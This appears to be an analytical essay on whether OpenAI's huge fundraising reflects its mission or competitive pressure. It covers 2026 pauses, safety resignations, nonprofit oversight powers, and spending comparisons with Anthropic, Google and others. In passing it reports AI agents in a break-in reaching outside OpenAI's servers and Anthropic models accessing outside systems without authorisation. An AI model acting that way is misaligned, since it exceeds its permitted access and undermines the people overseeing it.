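On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026). It proposed a stricter approach, under which labs would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI resumed training three days later, though it had described its framework for this documentation as unfinished.

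The pauses are better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's calls for the whole industry to slow down. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that in September the company said racing ahead "at all costs" seems absurd given the stakes. An industry-wide slowdown needn't weaken OpenAI's competitive position, whereas pausing alone could. But a lab motivated by competition might well have paused for a few weeks too if it faced angry lawmakers and nervous customers, so the pauses make the mission explanation only modestly more likely.

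### The safety staff who left

Days before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The pauses give that reply some support, but they don't resolve a complaint about how the company works the rest of the time.

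An earlier departure is more useful for explaining the investment because it involved a dispute over compute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. People familiar with the team's work told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it never received the promised share.

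If they are right, OpenAI's products and its safety research needed the same chips, and the products usually got them. That counts against the view that OpenAI raises money chiefly for its mission. OpenAI could answer that its products paid for the chips, but it knew this when it made the promise.

Resignations also have limits as evidence. Giving up a well-paid job makes a person's complaints more credible than an outsider's, but employees who are content with OpenAI's safety work rarely publish their reasons for staying. Some who leave also join competitors, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic. The timing of the safety chief's departure doesn't show that he foresaw the break-in or left in protest.

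### The safety powers in the state agreements

Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with California and Delaware, the directors of its business must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee must approve the company's safety decisions. In the agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI also accepts that the committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board.

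OpenAI deserves limited credit for these terms. The committee dates from May 2024, and OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee could already delay releases. But in December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have given the nonprofit no such role. The attorneys general insisted on keeping that role, so OpenAI's use of these powers is better evidence of its own priorities than the fact that they exist.

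The table gives the main findings of Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review. The coalition opposed the restructuring and so was likely to judge OpenAI strictly, but it credits the company with keeping several of its promises.

| Requirement | The coalition's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, but the year's incidents raise doubts about practice |
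| The committee can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter testified to two formal delays |
| The committee has a contractual right to approve safety decisions | Presumed compliant | OpenAI hasn't revealed the terms |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Potentially noncompliant | The nonprofit has no known staff for overseeing the company |
| Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | OpenAI had not named one, with the deadline in late October |

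Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit is the evidence most favourable to OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. He testified in May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. Few people outside OpenAI could have known about these delays, so the company can't have accepted them to impress the public. A lab that put its competitive position first would have had less reason to accept them than to pause after a scandal.

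But Kolter didn't say how long the delays lasted or what the committee had found. If each delay lasted a few days, the lack of resistance isn't surprising. It is also unclear whether the committee knew about the security failures that led to the break-in. Its members work part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

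Shareholders have some power over the directors as well. The coalition explains in its 2025 statement that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit chooses the replacements, but a director who put safety far ahead of profit might still be removed.

The nonprofit also has a financial reason to prefer speed. It will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was valued at about $500 billion in October 2025, so a tenfold rise from that point would make it worth around $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. More money would help the nonprofit's charitable work, but it also has to decide when to hold a product back.

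The mission-only rule also doesn't cover every business decision. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, and the agreement with California doesn't apply it to fundraising as such. Directors can therefore weigh shareholders' interests against the mission when they decide how much to raise or whether to accept an investor's terms, unless the decision also involves a safety or security issue.

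### Caution that also protects the business

OpenAI has repeatedly accepted delays of days or weeks, but none of these cases shows it accepting a lasting loss of position. The combined explanation predicts this pattern, because a lab that thinks its mission depends on being at the frontier will slow down only as much as it can without falling behind. A sensible commercial company would also accept short delays, since a disaster could drive away customers, prompt new laws or ruin a stock market listing. The unpublicised delays are the hardest to explain as good public relations, but they could still have protected OpenAI from releasing a faulty product.

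OpenAI released Astra before it had updated its framework, and when ChatGPT was short of chips, it did not give the safety team the compute it had promised. Both times it made the commercially attractive choice. Holding back in either case, when caution was bad for business, would have been stronger evidence that the mission came first. OpenAI can argue that neither choice was reckless and that early products helped to pay for safety work, but these decisions fit the competitive explanation better than a purely mission-based one.

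The decisions that outsiders can see are also an unrepresentative sample. Break-ins, resignations and lawsuits expose OpenAI's mistakes, while a model that the company holds back usually attracts no attention. The public learned of the committee's two formal delays only because Musk sued. But risks that OpenAI takes without consequence also go unseen, and the advice of 27 June might never have become public if the agents had stopped at OpenAI's own servers. The hidden decisions could therefore make OpenAI look either more or less faithful to its mission than the public ones do.

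## How OpenAI compares with other AI developers

OpenAI's own record can't show what it would have spent without its mission or without its rivals, but other developers come close to those two situations. Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, compete with OpenAI but aren't controlled by a charity. If they spend as much as OpenAI, competition is enough to produce such spending. Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI before 2019 have had much the same public mission as OpenAI today, but a different market position or strategy. If they have needed very different sums, the mission doesn't determine the amount.

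Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) describes the listing document the company filed in October, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the update with its latest results. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports what Anthropic raised in May, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) gives the proceeds of Anthropic's and SpaceX's listings. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, made the spending forecasts in the table early in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024, stated the company's total funding in a podcast interview in November 2025.

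| Developer | Stated purpose | Legal form | Main source of funds | Spent or raised | Revenue | Profit or loss | Users who don't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | PBC that a nonprofit controls | Investors and customers | $122 billion committed in March 2026; about $11 billion since | $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | Operating loss of $13.5 billion (same quarter) | About 92% |
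| Anthropic | Advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | PBC that its founders control | Investors and customers | $65 billion in May 2026; $81.3 billion in November | $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | Operating loss of $567 million (same quarter) | Not published |
| Google | To organise the world's information | Part of a listed company | Profits, mainly from advertising | $175–185 billion of capital spending forecast for 2026 | About $400 billion (2025) | Net profit of about $130 billion (2025) | Not published |
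| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Listed company | Profits from advertising | $115–135 billion of capital spending forecast for 2026 | About $200 billion (2025) | Net profit of about $60 billion (2025) | Not published |
| xAI | To understand the universe | Part of a listed company | SpaceX's revenue and investors | $85.7 billion from SpaceX's listing in June 2026, for the whole company | No separate figure | No separate figure | Not published |
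| Safe Superintelligence | To build a safe superintelligence | Private company | Investors | $3 billion in total by November 2025 | None | Not published | No product |
| OpenAI before 2019 | Much the same as now | Nonprofit | Donors | About $137 million in cash donations | None | – | No product |

### Rivals without a charity in control

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the AI spending of the largest cloud and internet companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted $156.1 billion in the first quarter and projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. Google's forecast for 2026 was more than double its 2025 budget, and Meta's was roughly double. OpenAI's lawyers had cited those 2025 budgets to California's attorney general.

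These totals exaggerate what the companies spend on the frontier. Google rents chips to cloud customers, and Meta uses its own to rank posts and choose advertisements. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. It's fairer to compare the compute each lab has for its own use, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts OpenAI narrowly ahead, but the estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind could easily have had more. Meta's lab was probably not in the lead, Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and SpaceX's AI division was probably fifth.

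Google, which is owned by ordinary shareholders, has built up about as much frontier compute as OpenAI. An organisation can therefore spend on this scale without a charitable mission, as the competitive explanation requires. This doesn't prove that OpenAI spends for the same reason as Google, because a lab with a different motive could spend as much.

Google is also an imperfect example of a lab without a mission, because DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. That is close to OpenAI's wording, and the people who run DeepMind may mean it. But Google has no nonprofit that can dismiss its board. The comparison therefore tests whether OpenAI's legal commitments affect its spending, and is less informative about its leaders' beliefs.

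Unlike OpenAI, Google and Meta pay for most of their AI work out of advertising profits, so the money never appears as a funding round. Ranking developers by the money they raise would therefore make it look as if Google needed almost nothing. OpenAI has no older business to fund its work, so it would have to ask investors for tens of billions of dollars whether it wanted the chips to benefit humanity or to gain market share.

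When a lab falls behind, its chips can end up rented to a rival. xAI built the Colossus data centres to train its own models, but SpaceX now rents capacity there to Anthropic. InterCapital, an investment site, puts the original price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave at 90 days' notice. That would come to as much as $45 billion. The deal has since grown to more than $100 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. SpaceX is thus helping a careful rival, for rent, without having promised to, whereas OpenAI has promised to assist such a rival under certain conditions and has never publicly done so.

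### Why Anthropic's loss is so much smaller

Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter was $567 million, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's $13.5 billion. Anthropic took in about $7 billion more than OpenAI and had about $6 billion less in costs ($17.5 billion against $23.5 billion), so revenue accounts for slightly more than half of the difference. (Deutscher gives the loss as $536 million, but Nolan and 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑*, both report $567 million.)

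Anthropic had unusual costs too, so they don't explain the gap. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and blamed its return to a loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs far more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Deutscher puts that charge at $5 billion. Anthropic also recorded $2 billion of non-cash costs for matching its employees' donations to charity. Leaving out charitable contributions and pay in shares, it made an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, while OpenAI made an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, so the gap is slightly wider on adjusted figures.

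The two companies also count revenue differently. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's online marketplaces. Anthropic counts these sales in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This doesn't change either company's loss, but if Anthropic used OpenAI's method, its revenue lead would shrink and its lower costs would explain more of the gap between their losses.

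Compute is only part of the difference in costs. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter. OpenAI's expected compute spending of $50 billion for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter, so compute may account for $2–3 billion of the $6 billion difference. Staff, sales and other expenses would make up the rest.

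The companies also use their compute for different customers. OpenAI runs a chatbot that most people use for free, while Anthropic has concentrated on businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic hasn't published how many people use its chatbot for free, so outsiders can't tell how much of the roughly $13 billion gap between the companies' quarterly results comes from free use. OpenAI could argue that its mission requires free access on this scale, and that may be right. But Anthropic says that it too is working for humanity and has made a different choice, so companies with nearly identical purposes can have very different financial results.

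### A small loss and a very large raise

Anthropic nearly breaks even, but it still raised $146 billion from its May round and its November listing. That is more than the roughly $133 billion OpenAI has raised since March, which includes $35 billion that Amazon may never have to pay.

Anthropic didn't need the money from its public share sale in November to pay its immediate bills. Its operations produced $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. That was more than twice the $70 billion in spending commitments that ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports as due within a year.

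Anthropic has made long-term commitments to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), it expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute not included in that total. The $895.4 billion is more than OpenAI's reported $665 billion, but the two figures may not cover the same years. 정 reports that only $447.5 billion of Anthropic's total is due by the end of 2030, which is about half of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030.

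In April, Axios relayed a Bloomberg report that contrasted Anthropic's "spending discipline" with OpenAI's heavy spending on compute. The contrast has since faded. Deutscher puts Anthropic's purchase commitments, excluding leases, at about $314 billion by the third quarter, nearly six times their level nine months earlier. You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If both trends continued, Anthropic would be spending more than OpenAI within about a year.

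Customer demand seems to have driven much of Anthropic's spending on compute. Its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were nearly five times as high. It ran short of compute, paid a premium for extra chips and then signed long contracts to avoid paying that premium again. Competition also increases the need for investment. A lab whose rivals hold down prices has less of its own money to spend on chips, so it needs more from investors even if its plans stay the same. Price cuts on new models and discounts in contracts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

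### Judging Anthropic's mission by the same standard

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes its stated public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". In its listing document, Anthropic told investors that it aims to "bring forth an age of miracles". These phrases are no better as evidence than OpenAI's, because they are just as broad and are easy to write, and the second appeared in a document that Anthropic used to sell shares.

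Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That looks small for a company whose leaders justify competing by pointing to safety, and it is well below the fifth of its compute that OpenAI promised to one safety team and reportedly never delivered. But safety research generally needs less compute than training frontier models does, as Anthropic pointed out in remarks relayed by IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so 6% of the compute could support much more than 6% of the researchers. Anthropic also chose which week to report, although it did publish an unflattering figure.

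Anthropic has supported one rule that would probably burden it more than its rivals. Since June it has advised governments to regulate large developers' models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of the threshold it had backed before. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in December that the lower limit might affect Anthropic more than most developers because it trains its models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This is better evidence of sincerity than a call for rules that would affect everyone equally. But McCandlish was also telling the public that Anthropic gets more out of its chips than its competitors do, which would have pleased shareholders two weeks after the company's shares began trading.

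There is evidence on the other side too. Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed outside systems without authorisation, and that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. It also warned investors that employees might leave if they felthe company wasn't living up to its values. So the mission helps Anthropic keep its staff, and even a purely commercial Anthropic would have good reason to go on stating it. The $2 billion of donation matching is ambiguous in the same way, because it funds charities and also makes Anthropic a more attractive employer.

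Anthropic's spending closely tracks its market position, but its conduct, like OpenAI's, doesn't settle whether its mission drives that spending. The two companies may have similar budgets because both are sincere about their missions, or because both are behaving like Google, as commercial companies.

### Similar missions on much smaller budgets

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and now spends at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, about ninety times as much, while its public mission has hardly changed. OpenAI, which ran on donations before 2019, has also increased its spending while its mission has hardly changed.

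The technology changed over those years, so an early budget can't show what the mission costs now. Safe Superintelligence is a better comparison because it is working on the same technology at the same time. Sutskever, whose 2017 emails argued that OpenAI needed more chips, founded the company to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before then. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion, less than the cash OpenAI burns in a typical month of 2026.

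In the podcast interview, Sutskever said that the difference in money for research is smaller than it looks, because larger labs use much of their compute to serve customers and spread the rest over many products and projects. He also argued that a lab doesn't need the largest possible computer to test a different idea. His view carries some weight, though he was also explaining why investors should back a company with far less compute than its rivals.

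Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence can check whether he is right, because the company hasn't released a model. Its budget shows that people can pursue a mission like OpenAI's with far less money, but not that they can succeed.

Among these developers, those that sell frontier models spend tens of billions of dollars a year, while those without products have managed on a few billion or much less. High spending is more consistently associated with selling frontier models than with having a mission. The most useful comparison would be a lab with a mission like OpenAI's, a product near the frontier and a small budget, but no American lab in the table has all three. That could be because the combination is impossible, as the combined explanation implies, or because nobody has tried it.

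### Whether the frontier costs this much

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which seems to make such a lab more plausible. That figure includes the reinforcement learning that comes after the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on LessWrong. McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only from more compute, according to IT之家.

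An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a lab gets 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ calculations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Anthropic spent about 70 times as much on compute in the third quarter alone.

Vladimir Nesov argues in a comment on that post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more. He considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them, which would still cost only about $420 million, an amount many companies could afford.

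Chinese developers have reported much lower figures. DeepSeek wrote in December 2024 that the final training of its V3 model had taken 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. Chinese labs' total budgets are also much smaller than Anthropic's. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog, cites Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less, even after adjusting for the shorter periods their accounts cover. Compute was also the largest expense at both.

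American labs dispute how much of this saving is real. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can pass on some of its abilities cheaply. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese company, Moonshot, of doing the same with Claude. DeepSeek's researchers denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages they trained on could contain text generated by them.

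How Chinese labs reached this level affects how much money OpenAI needs. If they did it mainly through their own work, a good model costs far less than American budgets suggest. If they relied on distillation, somebody still had to pay for the original model, and a lab can't reach the frontier first by copying. In either case, a mission-driven lab willing to stay some months behind could manage with much less money, but OpenAI's charter says it has to be at the cutting edge.

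The stronger reply on OpenAI's behalf is that a final training run is a small part of what a lab pays for. If OpenAI uses half of this year's expected $50 billion of compute for research, that half would pay for about 180 training runs of 10²⁶ calculations each. Most research compute goes to experiments, which is how researchers find better algorithms.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

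progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, a lab that doubles both its labour and its compute doubles its rate of progress. If it can add only compute, it needs about 4.7 times as much for the same result. Tadepalli points out that AI systems now supply some of the labour, which gives a lab a strong incentive to buy more compute to test the ideas those systems produce. On this view, AI that helps with research will increase a lab's need for money, at least while the lab wants to go as fast as it can.

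The reply shows that staying at the frontier costs billions of dollars a year, but not that building AGI requires $122 billion by a particular date. Faster experiments speed up progress, but how fast a lab needs to move depends largely on its rivals. The need for inference and most of the new data centres depends on how many customers a lab wants to serve. A lab with good ideas, few users and some patience could avoid much of this spending, but it would give up the position that OpenAI says its mission requires.

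### Developers that react to one another

These developers did not make their decisions independently, which weakens the comparisons. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, Sutskever co-founded both OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI. Their similar missions and beliefs about compute may therefore come from a few people who once worked together.

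OpenAI's and Google's budgets are also connected. OpenAI's founders set their first funding target with Google's spending in mind, and Google sped up its own AI work after ChatGPT appeared. If OpenAI first spent heavily because of its mission and Google followed to protect its business, their budgets would now look alike even though only Google's spending began as a response to competition. Similar budgets therefore don't show which company prompted the other to spend.

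The same companies also have several roles in the market. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google competes with Anthropic and sells it computing capacity. Google and the chip designer Broadcom together account for nearly a third of Anthropic's commitments. Part of one developer's spending is therefore another's revenue, and adding their budgets together would count some of the same chips twice.

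The labs have also begun to respond to each other's proposals for restraint. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well successive OpenAI models predict text after the first stage of training. He suggested that each lab use this measure to set limits that it wouldn't cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's record. If the labs adopted and kept to such limits, their later budgets would show how much of their present spending came from trying to stay ahead of one another.
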